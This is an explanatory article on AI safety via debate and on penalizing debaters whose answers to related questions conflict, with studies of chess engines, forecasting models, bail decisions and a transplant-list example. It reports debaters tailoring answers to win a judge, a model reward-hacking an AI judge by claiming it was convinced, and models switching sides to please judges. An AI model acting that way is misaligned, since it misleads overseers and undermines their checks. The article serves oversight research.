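# Consistency enforcement across related questions as a check on persuasive AI debaters

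## Why hold an AI debater to its own words

AI safety via debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than the people in charge of them. Two AI debaters argue over a question, and a judge, either a human or a weaker AI model, decides which one argued better. The proposal is part of scalable oversight, the study of how a limited supervisor can check the work of a more capable system. Consistency enforcement adds a step in which the same debater answers many related questions and is penalized when its answers conflict.

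### The debate game

The rules come from *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and debaters learn it by self-play, practising against copies of themselves, much as programs learned Go. The method depends on the empirical claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, a debater that plays to win does best by telling the truth.

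Suppose two AI debaters are arguing about where someone should go on vacation, and one proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds better because it is warmer, until the first debater points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who would never have thought of the passport can still follow each step. The exchange covers only one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, but if both debaters are strong, each has picked its best arguments, so the path is evidence about the whole tree.

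Irving and colleagues gave this a mathematical form. They modeled the judge as an algorithm $H$ that answers a question $q$ with yes or no in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If a lone debater gives the judge evidence $x$, the answer is yes when some $x$ makes $H(q,x)$ accept. If an opponent can then reply with $y$, a yes requires an $x$ that $H$ accepts whatever the reply: $\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)$. Each further turn adds a quantifier. With polynomially many turns and perfect play, this judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. They offered this as an analogy and expected no practical system to reach it.

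One of their examples already relies on consistency. Alice claims to know how many prime numbers lie below some huge $x$. The judge can't count them, so Alice must also state how many lie below $x/2$, which fixes the count for each half of the range. Because the two counts must add up to her total, a false total means at least one of them is false too, and her opponent Bob says which. Alice then splits that half again, and so on, until the dispute concerns a single number that the judge can test. The judge only has to add, subtract and check that one number.

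The 2018 experiment bears even more directly on holding a debater to its words. It used images of handwritten digits, with software in every role. The judge, an image classifier, saw only the four or six pixels that the debaters revealed in turn. The honest debater argued for the true digit and the liar against it. In one version, the liar won if the judge ended up at any wrong digit, so it could steer toward a 3 and finish with an 8. In the other, it had to name its false digit before the first pixel was revealed. This requirement raised the honest debater's win rate from 74.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 59.7% to 85.2% with four. The liar could still choose whichever lie suited the image best, but it could no longer change lies halfway. Revealed pixels are always genuine, unlike statements in a debate, so we can infer little from the size of the effect about arguments in words.

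In the 2018 design, that commitment lasted for only one debate. Each debate was independent of the others, and Irving and colleagues argued that a debater's memory of past debates would make no difference to optimal play. This independence is harmless if the judge always sees through the false answer, because a debater that defends a claim in one debate and its denial in another will lose one of them. But the debater can win both if the judge makes mistakes.

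### Persuasion without truth

Judges make some predictable mistakes. The 2018 proposal raised the problem of belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) described debate as an amplifier of the judge's strengths and weaknesses. Strong judges can follow reasoning they could not have produced, because they can check whether it is consistent with itself and with facts they can verify, but weak judges reward debaters for appealing to the judges' prejudices.

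Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how much style can shift a verdict. They had language models write 68 debates about detective stories with known culprits. In 64 of these, one side used a rhetorical device (jargon, padding, fallacies, or a framing meant to anchor the reader early). That side accused the culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others. Across 369 human judges, the devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward whichever side used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers kept only debates in which the device had swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure describes selected tricks rather than ordinary rhetoric. Judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Among the 242 judges who explained their verdicts, those who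 concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, against 46% for the others. This is only a correlation, so pointing judges toward such evidence might not make them more accurate.

A debater that makes only true statements can still mislead a judge by choosing which truths to show and how to frame them. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) examines this problem. Training can make matters worse. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found that a model rewarded by an AI judge, with no opponent, learned tricks such as announcing that the judge was already convinced.

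Debate can still improve judges' answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues compared human and AI judges on 100 pairs of statements about science and technology. Each pair had one true and one false statement of similar length and detail. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued the two sides, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. Across five versions of the experiment, 507 people chose a statement before the exchange and again afterward. In one version, a single AI adviser replaced the debaters and argued for one answer, right or wrong, while the judge asked it questions.

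| Judge | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (92) | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Humans (80) | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The human gain from debate is statistically significant, as are the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small open model. The other two changes could be due to chance. People who heard the single adviser became more confident, going from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, but not more accurate. Among those who read a debate, 21% moved from the false statement to the true one and 4% moved the other way. That favors debate, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

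Carro and colleagues told both debaters to keep to a coherent line of reasoning. A debater assigned the false side on supersonic aircraft had to maintain throughout that nobody had ever built a reliable one, and to fit 1970s aviation policy into that story. Among the 45 people who had started out with the false general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so more than half still preferred the false statement after reading a direct rebuttal. No group read debates conducted without this instruction, so the study cannot show whether consistency helped the false side, hurt it or had no effect.

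### Questions without an answer key

Carro and colleagues could calculate those percentages because their questions had answers anyone can look up, such as whether Concorde flew. They chose such topics because subjects on which people hold strong prior beliefs, such as politics, often have no agreed truth against which to score a judge. Moral disputes have the same problem. In an earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues used 145 moral dilemmas and opinion questions, so they could measure which debater won but not whether the judge was right.

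More research may not supply an answer key for questions about values. Irving and Askell define the target of alignment as the answer a person would give in what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, with unlimited time and knowledge and with their biases removed. They expect people to still disagree about right and wrong even then. The 2018 proposal conceded that a reader might trust debate to tell a cat from a dog in a photograph and still doubt it on complex moral questions, and OpenAI's summary *AI safety via debate* (2018) listed value-laden questions among the tests still to run.

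A judge in a moral dispute can rarely show that a verdict is false, but can sometimes show that two verdicts conflict. If a debater claims that a longer expected life always earns a patient priority, and then denies priority to the patient with the longer expected life, the judge needs no theory of medical ethics to see that the debater must revise or drop at least one of the statements. The conflict alone doesn't show which one. Checking for consistency therefore gives the judge much less than an answer key would, but more than judging each question separately.

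### What counts as a conflict

Consistency enforcement checks for three kinds of conflict in what a debater says. The first is between parallel cases, which are cases that a stated principle seems to cover equally. A debater that decides two parallel cases differently must give the judge a relevant difference, meaning a feature that justifies the different verdicts. The second is between answers to different wordings of one question. "Should the younger patient move up the list?" and "Should the older patient move down to make room?" may describe the same decision but appeal to different sympathies. The third is between what the debater says now and its earlier commitments. A commitment is a statement recorded as the debater's own, to which the judge can later hold it, including a premise it granted in passing while arguing about something else.

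A set of questions can be used as a consistency check when the correct answers must be related in a known way. If a debater's answers don't fit that relation, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody knows the correct answers. The prime counts are an example, and researchers have built similar checks for tasks in which they could not verify any single answer.

Consistency is the absence of conflict among a debater's answers, and it can be very easy to achieve. A debater that gave a verdict on each of a hundred hospital cases, with no reasons, could hardly contradict itself, because nothing would tie one verdict to the next. Coherence also requires mutual support, so that the answers follow from shared principles and each gives some reason to expect the others. A penalty for conflict therefore does little to constrain a debater until it has to state its reasons.

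### The transplant list

Suppose a hospital asks two debaters for advice on its transplant list. Question 1 is whether a 30-year-old should rank above a 60-year-old with equal need. One debater says yes, because patients with more expected years of life should get priority. Its opponent says no, because life expectancy should not count. The judge sides with the first debater.

Question 2 is whether a patient should rank above another patient of the same age who has a disability that shortens life. The winning reason from Question 1 seems to apply unchanged, since the patient without the disability can expect to live longer. Many people who accepted that reason in Question 1 will be reluctant to accept it here. The first debater has to answer again, and its answer depends on what kind of debater it is.

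A tailoring debater picks the most persuasive answer to each question without regard to its other answers. It predicts that the judge will dislike ranking disabled patients lower, so it answers no and argues that the expected length of a life should not count. That may be a good argument, but its opponent made the same one on Question 1 and lost. Under the 2018 rules, the two debates are separate games, so the debater isn't penalized for the reversal. Real models behave somewhat like this. In the 2025 study, Carro and colleagues recorded which side each of four models took when simply asked, then told it to pick a side to defend before a judge whose description clashed with that view. The models often switched to the side the judge would like, and switched far less when the prompt didn't describe the judge. The prompt had told them to convince the judge, so the result shows what models do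 when the goal is persuasion, as it is in the debate game.

A consistent but wrong debater applies the same mistaken view to every question. It again says that the disabled patient ranks lower, for the reason it already gave, and it will answer the same way about any further pair. We can call this debater wrong only by stipulating that a disability should not lower a patient's rank. Some people would defend the debater's view, and there is no answer key that could prove them wrong.

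An honest debater gives the answer it believes is right and the reason it actually relies on. If it answers no to Question 2, it has to reconcile that with its answer to Question 1. It might argue that expected years should count only when the gap comes from age. Anyone who lives long enough is first young and then old, so a preference for the young can treat people alike over whole lives, whereas a person with a lasting disability would come last every time. Or the debater might concede that its first reason was too broad and withdraw it.

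The honest debater and the tailoring debater both answered yes and then no, so their records look much alike. Only their explanations separate them, and a skilled tailoring debater can produce explanations too. The consistent but wrong debater never contradicted itself, so a rule that only counts contradictions would favor it over the other two.

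## Finding errors without knowing the right answers

A judge can count a debater's contradictions only after working out which answers are incompatible. In the prime number example, answers were incompatible if two of the counts did not add up to the third. Computer scientists have since generalized such checks and tried them on chess engines, forecasting models and models that make bail decisions. They have learned the most from forecasting, because the true answers eventually arrive, so they can test whether the models that contradict themselves least are also the most accurate.

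### How a conflict proves an error

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, considered a model $f$ that gives an answer $f(x)$ to any question $x$. Nobody knows the true answer, but they assume that one exists. A consistency check pairs a relation $P$ among questions with a relation $Q$ among answers. People must be able to verify both relations, and whenever some questions stand in $P$, their true answers must stand in $Q$. The model is consistent on the check if its own answers always do the same. For a check on two questions, $x$ and $y$, this means:

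$$\text{if } P(x, y) \text{ holds, then } Q\big(f(x), f(y)\big) \text{ holds.}$$

Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. A team can't win the tournament without surviving the group stage, so the questions "Will Argentina win?" and "Will Argentina survive the group stage?" have the relation $P$ that a yes to the first implies a yes to the second. Correct answers must then have the relation $Q$ that the second probability is at least as high as the first. The model's answers violate $Q$, so at least one is wrong. Because this check doesn't depend on how well Argentina plays, anyone can follow it without knowing that, but it also can't show whether the 50% is too high, the 40% is too low, or both.

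A single violation proves that there is an error, but passing every check doesn't prove that the answers are right. A model that gave Argentina a 2% chance of winning and a 3% chance of getting past the group stage would pass, even if the team were very good. Software engineers have long accepted this limit in metamorphic testing, where they compare several runs of a program because they don't know what any single run should produce.

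Fluri and colleagues mostly used relations that hold without exception, so that every violation would be a genuine error, and accepted that they would miss some errors. Anyone who penalizes debaters for inconsistency faces the same choice. Looser relations catch more errors but also produce more false alarms, in which a debater is penalized for an apparent contradiction caused by random variation, a bad paraphrase or a legitimate distinction.

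### Chess, forecasts and bail

Chess engines play far better than any human, so people can't grade an engine's evaluation of a single position. But a beginner can see that certain pairs of positions must have the same value. For example, if a board has no pawns and neither side can castle, turning it by 90 degrees doesn't change the position's value, because pawns are the only pieces whose moves depend on direction. Fluri and colleagues tested such pairs on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that scores each position from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to 1 (a win). The table gives the share of positions in which two scores that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

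| Pair of positions | Number tested | Gap above 0.05 | Gap above 0.25 | Gap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or reflected | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Before and after the engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Before and after the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| White and Black swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

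Large gaps are rare, but some are extreme. In one position from a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After Black made that move, the engine put the chance at 0%, because the move let White checkmate.

Making the engine stronger, by letting it examine eight times as many positions before scoring, reduced the number of these failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Searching for failures deliberately had a larger effect. The researchers replaced random boards with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the boards on which the scores diverge most. With the engine at one fixed strength, gaps above 0.75 appeared in 0.09% of the boards from this search, nine times the rate in random boards (0.01%). Gaps above 0.05 were less common in the search than in random sampling (8.9% of boards against 15.0%), so the search's advantage was in finding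 the worst failures. In a debate, the opponent could run this search, since it gains by finding pairs of questions on which the other side's answers conflict.

The forecasting test used two OpenAI models of the time, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, and 380 questions in 1,220 variants. It covered four relations:

- An event and its negation must have probabilities that add up to 1.
- Paraphrases of a question must get the same answer.
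- Forecasts for successive years must move in the only possible direction. The men's 100-meter world record, for instance, can't get slower.
- Conditional probabilities must obey Bayes' rule, $\Pr(A \mid B)\Pr(B) = \Pr(B \mid A)\Pr(A)$, because each side is the probability that both events happen.

The researchers scored the size of each violation from 0 to 1 and called anything above 0.2 strong. GPT-4 had strong violations on 10.9% of the negation checks, 12.5% of the paraphrase checks and 16.0% of the forecasts over successive years. GPT-3.5-turbo's rates were much higher, at 52.6%, 30.8% and 42.0%. The gap was much smaller on Bayes' rule, where GPT-3.5-turbo had strong violations on 68.6% of the checks and GPT-4 on 58.8%. To see how much of this was chance, the researchers asked the models exactly the same question four times. Random variation explained less than a fifth of the strong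 violations.

Bail decisions are closer to a moral dispute, since people disagree about who should get bail and the outcome can't always settle the matter. If a court jails a suspect, nobody learns whether that person would have offended again. The researchers made ten altered copies of each of 1,560 real suspects' records, changing the number of past crimes or the seriousness of the charge. Then they asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one.

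This failure rate is much lower than in forecasting. Fluri and colleagues suggest that the bail records contained so few details that the model could apply a simple rule, and simple rules are mostly consistent. They add that such decisions need not be legally correct. A model that refused bail to everyone would have had no violations, and a debater could likewise be consistent but wrong.

In their other legal test, the number of inconsistencies found depended heavily on which fact the researchers reworded. A classifier predicted whether the facts of a case amounted to a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the prediction. When the researchers reworded the fact to which the classifier gave the most weight, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped, along with 7% of its "violation" predictions.

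### Putting a price on a conflict

A rule that penalizes conflicts must measure their size, or it will treat a slip of one percentage point like a flat contradiction. The 2023 tests used a different measure for each relation, which made the sizes of conflicts hard to compare. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) devised a single measure for ten checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. Four of the ten appear below, where $F(P)$ is the probability the forecaster gives to the statement $P$.

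| Check | What the forecaster is asked | What the answers must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | $P$, and not $P$ | $F(P) + F(\neg P) = 1$ |
| Paraphrase | $P$, and $Q$ with the same meaning | $F(P) = F(Q)$ |
| Consequence | $P$, and $Q$ which follows from it | $F(P) \le F(Q)$ |
| Conditional probability | $P$; $Q$ if $P$ happens; both | $F(P)\,F(Q \mid P) = F(P \wedge Q)$ |

The measure is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. Suppose a model in 2024 gives the Democrats a 60% chance of winning the presidential election and also a 60% chance of not winning it. If the model had to trade at those prices, a trader could sell it both bets for 60 cents each. Exactly one bet would pay out a dollar, so the trader would keep 20 cents whoever won. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

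If prices were fixed, the trader could repeat the trick forever for unlimited profit. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market in which prices move as the trader bets. A trader who moves the price of a statement from $p_0$ to $p_1$ receives $\ln(p_1/p_0)$ dollars if the statement turns out true and $\ln\big((1-p_1)/(1-p_0)\big)$ dollars if it turns out false, where a negative amount is a loss.

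With both prices at 0.6, the trader's best plan is to push both down to 0.5. The trader then receives $\ln(0.5/0.6) \approx -0.182$ on the true statement and $\ln(0.5/0.4) \approx 0.223$ on the false one. The total is a profit of about 0.04, or four cents, whichever statement is true.

The general formula for negation follows the same steps. The trader moves the price of $P$ to some $p$ and the price of its negation to $1-p$, so that the new prices are consistent. The total profit is then

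$$2\ln p - \ln F(P) - \ln\big(1 - F(\neg P)\big) \quad \text{if } P \text{ is true},$$

$$2\ln(1-p) - \ln\big(1 - F(P)\big) - \ln F(\neg P) \quad \text{if } P \text{ is false}.$$

Raising $p$ increases the first amount and lowers the second. The trader wants the smaller of the two to be as large as possible, which happens when they are equal. Solving for that $p$ and substituting it back gives the guaranteed profit:

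$$V = -2 \ln\left( \sqrt{F(P)\,(1 - F(\neg P))} + \sqrt{(1 - F(P))\,F(\neg P)} \right)$$

If the two answers add up to 1, the expression in the large brackets equals 1 and the profit is zero. For answers of 0.5 and 0.6, the expression is $\sqrt{0.2} + \sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.995$, which gives a profit of about 0.01. For 0.6 and 0.6, it is $2\sqrt{0.24} \approx 0.980$, and the profit is about 0.04. The first pair's sum exceeds 1 by 0.1 and the second's by 0.2, so doubling the excess roughly quadruples the profit.

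Small inconsistencies yield almost no profit. Answers of 0.5 and 0.51, for example, yield only 0.0001. The same gap yields more when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 miss a total of 1 by 0.1, as do 0.5 and 0.6, but the profit is nearly six times as large. This seems right, because estimating the same risk at both 1% and 11% is a more serious inconsistency than estimating it at both 40% and 50%.

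Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed when the profit reached 0.01, the amount that forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 would yield. By that standard, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks, 56% of the paraphrase checks, 41% of the conditional checks and 27% of the consequence checks on questions taken from forecasting websites.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

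To compare consistency with accuracy, the researchers used questions whose outcomes were already known. They took 242 from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold, and a language model wrote another 1,000 from news articles. All of them concerned events after the forecasting models' training data ended. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The forecasters were models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The analysis left out any that scored worse than 0.25.

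The table gives the correlation between a forecaster's average betting loss on a check and its Brier score. A value near 1 means the forecasters with the worst conflicts were also the least accurate.

| Check | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| "Either $P$ or $Q$" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
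| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions. Negation predicted it on one set but correlated in the wrong direction on the other. With only about a dozen forecasters, individual figures may owe a good deal to chance. Paleka and colleagues also acknowledge that part of the correlation arises because better models are better at everything. For comparison, they correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a general exam in academic subjects, and got 0.55 for the website questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The ten checks together did only slightly better than this exam, which doesn't test forecasting. Their lead was larger under a second measure, which compares each conflict with what random sampling error could produce and gave correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

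The checks may differ partly because some are easier than others to pass without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster could answer 50% to every question and still pass the negation and paraphrase checks. It would also pass the consequence check, and seven of the ten checks in all. But it would fail the conditional check, which would require an answer of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ where it had answered 0.5. To pass that check, a forecaster has to give an answer other than 50% to at least one question, which may be why the check is more informative about accuracy.

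Newer models also contradict themselves. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested fifteen, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked about the next day's return, which they divided into four ranges. An event was that the return would fall in one particular range, or in any of two or three particular ranges, which makes 14 possible events. The model gave a probability for each event in a separate session.

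Andrews and Sarkar calculated the largest profit that any combination of bets on the 14 events could guarantee for each dollar staked, rather than checking chosen pairs. This profit is zero exactly when a single probability distribution fits all the answers, by a theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. In one case a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighboring ranges, which add up to 0.7833, but gave 0.8167 to the return falling in either range. A trader who buys the two separate bets and sells the combined one gains 0.0334 whatever the stock does. Divided by the three bets, that is about 1.1 cents for each dollar staked.

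The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents on the dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models hardly differed in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the rankings by profit and by accuracy agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean the same order. Some models' training data ran past the test dates and may have included the actual stock returns, which could have distorted their accuracy scores.

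So the link between consistency and accuracy holds in newer models, at least on stock returns. But it is an observation about existing models, and others may not show it. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly coherent but useless. Nothing in training has pushed existing models toward that sort of dogmatism, but a penalty for inconsistency might, and the correlation could then disappear.

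### How the questions are put

A model's consistency also depends on how the questions are asked. Andrews and Sarkar added remarks from an imaginary user to GPT-OSS-120B's prompts. Guaranteed profits rose even after irrelevant remarks such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way", and rose most when the user reported feeling optimistic or having a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Such remarks could increase the conflict tenfold. Chance explains little of this, since 95% of the model's answers were identical across five repetitions. A debater has even more incentive to respond to its audience's mood.

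The conflicts almost vanished when the same model received all 14 questions in one prompt. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same effect with three other models and 30 sets of related forecasting questions. The sets tested whether the models gave equal probabilities to different descriptions of one event, made the probabilities of exclusive outcomes add up to 1, and never rated an event as more likely than something it implied. When each question was asked in a separate conversation, almost every model broke each of these rules in more than half of the sets. Within one conversation, the failure rate fell to 10% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set out of 30 for the smaller Gemma 4.

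Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models know the rules of probability but have no lasting set of beliefs to apply them to. A debater that can see its earlier answers can make the next one fit, whether or not they were right, so its consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. Related questions are more likely to expose an error if the debater answers each one without seeing the others.

### Making the answers agree

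If inconsistent forecasters tend to be less accurate, making a forecaster consistent might make it more accurate. Fluri and colleagues tried a simple version of this in 2023. They told GPT-4 to write the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

Paleka and colleagues automated the correction. Their program took a question, generated a related one, and asked GPT-4o-mini both. It then calculated the prices the imaginary trader would move the answers to, and returned the corrected answer to the original question. It could repeat the procedure on the corrected answers. Four rounds with the negation check reduced the average betting loss on negation from 0.036 to 0.004. But the loss on the conditional check rose from 0.062 to 0.131, and the average over all ten checks rose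 from 0.030 to 0.046. The forecasts also became less accurate, with the Brier score increasing from 0.185 to 0.201.

Correcting with other checks worked better. Four rounds with paraphrases lowered the Brier score to 0.175, and four with a check on how forecasts respond to possible evidence lowered it to 0.173. But Paleka and colleagues concluded that correction produced no reliable gain in accuracy or on the checks they had not corrected for. They warned that a model trained to be consistent might learn to score well on consistency checks without forecasting better.

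*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecaster that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. These can't both be right, because every five-point win is also a one-point win. The smallest correction moves both answers to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both answers improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first answer was exactly right and the correction makes it wrong. A theorem about coherent probabilities guarantees that the total squared error over the two answers falls in either case, but someone who needed only the first answer can still end up with a worse one.

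Yuan and colleagues then compared several ways of removing conflicts from the forecasts of GPT-5.1, which could search the web. They used 1,587 questions that a forecasting benchmark had released between May and July 2026, and another model wrote roughly six related questions for each. For their own method, they trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts in a group and the reasoning behind them, then revise the forecasts. The training rewarded accuracy and penalized inconsistency and straying far from the original forecasts. The table gives the change in the Brier score and in one type of conflict, where the probabilities of exclusive outcomes don't add up to 1.

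| Method | Change in forecasting error | Change in conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest correction that removes every conflict | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to reconcile its forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained model, no penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Trained model, no access to the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |

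The two methods that removed every conflict did little for accuracy or harmed it. The trained model did best, but it was just as accurate without the penalty for inconsistency, since the difference between 9.3% and 9.7% is well within chance. Its accuracy did depend on the reasoning. The related questions mattered less than one might expect. When the researchers replaced them with ten attempts at the same question, the trained model's error still fell by 8.9%.

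For debate, this suggests that a contradiction is useful because of the argument it starts. The penalty in this experiment improved only consistency, whereas a model that could see why each forecast came out as it did improved on the forecasts. A judge who knows only that two answers conflict, as in the first row of the table, can do little better than compromise between them, but hearing the debaters' reasons for each answer gives the judge a chance of working out which one to give up.

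Training on accuracy alone tends to improve consistency too. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on forecasting questions. On the checks published by Paleka and colleagues, the model's betting losses fell by 15% overall. They fell by 75% for conjunctions ("both $P$ and $Q$"), 67% for consequences and 33% for paraphrases, but consistency on negation got worse. Moral disputes have no outcomes to train on, so developers would have to penalize inconsistency directly. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Andrews, the economist behind the stock-return study, proposes a penalty that increases with the size of the conflict and requires no answer key. The experiments so far give little reason to think that such a penalty would by itself make a model more accurate.

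### Which relations carry over to moral questions

The proof that a violation reveals an error assumes that every question has a true answer. Some philosophers deny this of moral questions. If they are right, two conflicting verdicts on the transplant list don't show that the debater has said something false, but the hospital still can't follow all of the debater's advice, which is reason enough to ask the debater to reconsider.

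The negation check also works on questions about what someone must do, provided the judge negates the claim correctly. A debater can't consistently both assert and deny that the hospital must rank the younger patient first. But "the hospital must rank the younger patient first" and "the hospital must not rank the younger patient first" are not negations of each other. Both are false if the hospital may choose either order, for example by drawing lots. A debater that rejects both has not contradicted itself, so penalizing it would be a mistake. This problem seldom arises with forecasting questions, because an event either happens or it doesn't.

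Paraphrase checks carry over too, since two sentences with the same meaning should get the same verdict, but it can be hard to tell when the meaning is the same. Moving the younger patient up and moving the older patient down can produce the same list, but someone who thinks taking away a place is worse than withholding one will say the two questions differ in a way that matters. That objection doesn't arise for a factual question, such as one about banana exports.

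The consequence check carries over when the consequence follows by logic alone. If every patient under 40 should rank above every patient over 55, then a 30-year-old should rank above a 60-year-old, and a debater that accepts the first claim can't consistently reject the second. Most of the other relations in this research look like logic but depend on a further premise. In chess, the rules of the game guarantee that swapping White and Black makes no difference. The corresponding check on the transplant list would be to swap two patients' names and change nothing else. The names should then trade places in the ranking, but only because of a moral premise that hardly anyone would dispute, which is that a patient's name gives no claim to an organ.

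The bail test depended on a stronger assumption, that a longer criminal record should never help a suspect. A similar rule for the transplant list would be that a patient's rank must not fall when doctors raise their estimate of the patient's life expectancy. People who think expected years should count will accept this rule, but people who think the sickest should come first may reject it, because a longer life expectancy can be a sign that the patient is in less danger. A judge who enforced the rule on both debaters would be siding with the first group before the debate began.

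The rules of probability also apply to a debater's stated confidence in a moral claim. A debater that is 60% sure that age should count and 60% sure that it should not has made the same mistake as the election forecaster, and the formula would give it the same score of 0.04, even though no event will settle the bet. This tests how the debater handles uncertainty, but not whether its verdicts on different patients are consistent with each other.

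That requires a premise connecting the two patients, which the judge can take from the debater instead of choosing one itself. In Question 1, the winning debater said that patients with more expected years of life should get priority. This principle works like the relation between $P$ and $Q$, because it requires that of any two patients with equal need, the one with more expected years rank higher. The judge can then test the debater on as many pairs of patients as it likes, including the pair in Question 2. The opponent never accepted the principle, so it can answer those questions differently without contradicting itself.

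## Rewording the question and changing the audience

A judge can test a debater without a new case by rewording the original question or having the debater answer it before a different audience. Neither change should affect the verdict. It is hard, though, to make sure the new wording means the same thing and to tell a real change of verdict from ordinary variation.

### Running a paraphrase check

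To run the check, someone first writes variants of the question. Question 1 could be worded as "Should the hospital rank the 30-year-old first?" or "Should the hospital put the 60-year-old behind the 30-year-old?" With two patients and no ties, answering yes to either wording puts the 30-year-old first and answering no puts the 60-year-old first, so a debater should give both the same answer.

A careless rewording changes the question. "The 60-year-old is at the top of the list. Should the hospital move her down?" resembles the second wording, but she already holds first place, which reintroduces the difference between taking a place away and withholding one. "Should the hospital pass over the older patient because of her age?" is worse because it adds a reason. A debater that favors the younger patient because of the extra years of life, not because of youth itself, could honestly answer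 no.

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) used 218 pairs of questions that reversed what happens if the person does nothing. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which is suffering in the road. In the first version, a friend will put it down only if the driver asks. In the second, the friend will do so unless the driver objects. Someone who wants the deer put down should say yes to asking and no to objecting, so here a consistent view requires opposite answers. Saying no both times leaves the deer alive in one version and dead in the other. Eight models answered no both times in 6% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 55% (Gemma-3-12B) of pairs. The average was 30% on these pairs, which the researchers had picked because different ethical theories clashed on them, and 17% on pairs drawn at random from their larger pool.

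The double no, which they call a bias, isn't always a contradiction. A person who thinks that interfering needs more justification than standing by can consistently answer no to both versions. Whether the judge should count it as a conflict depends on the reason the debater gave. If the reason was that the deer is suffering, it applies equally in both versions, and the debater needs to explain why it didn't lead to the same choice in each.

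The second step is therefore to verify that the variants mean the same thing. Two people could separately write down, for each wording, what happens to each patient after a yes and after a no, who holds which place beforehand, and which reasons the wording mentions. If their notes for two wordings differ, the check shouldn't treat those wordings as one question. The opponent may suggest variants but shouldn't approve them, since it gains from a variant that only looks equivalent.

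Next, the debater answers each variant several times, each time in a fresh session so that it can't fit one answer to another. A language model's wording is partly random, so the same version of a close question can produce a yes in one session and a no in the next.

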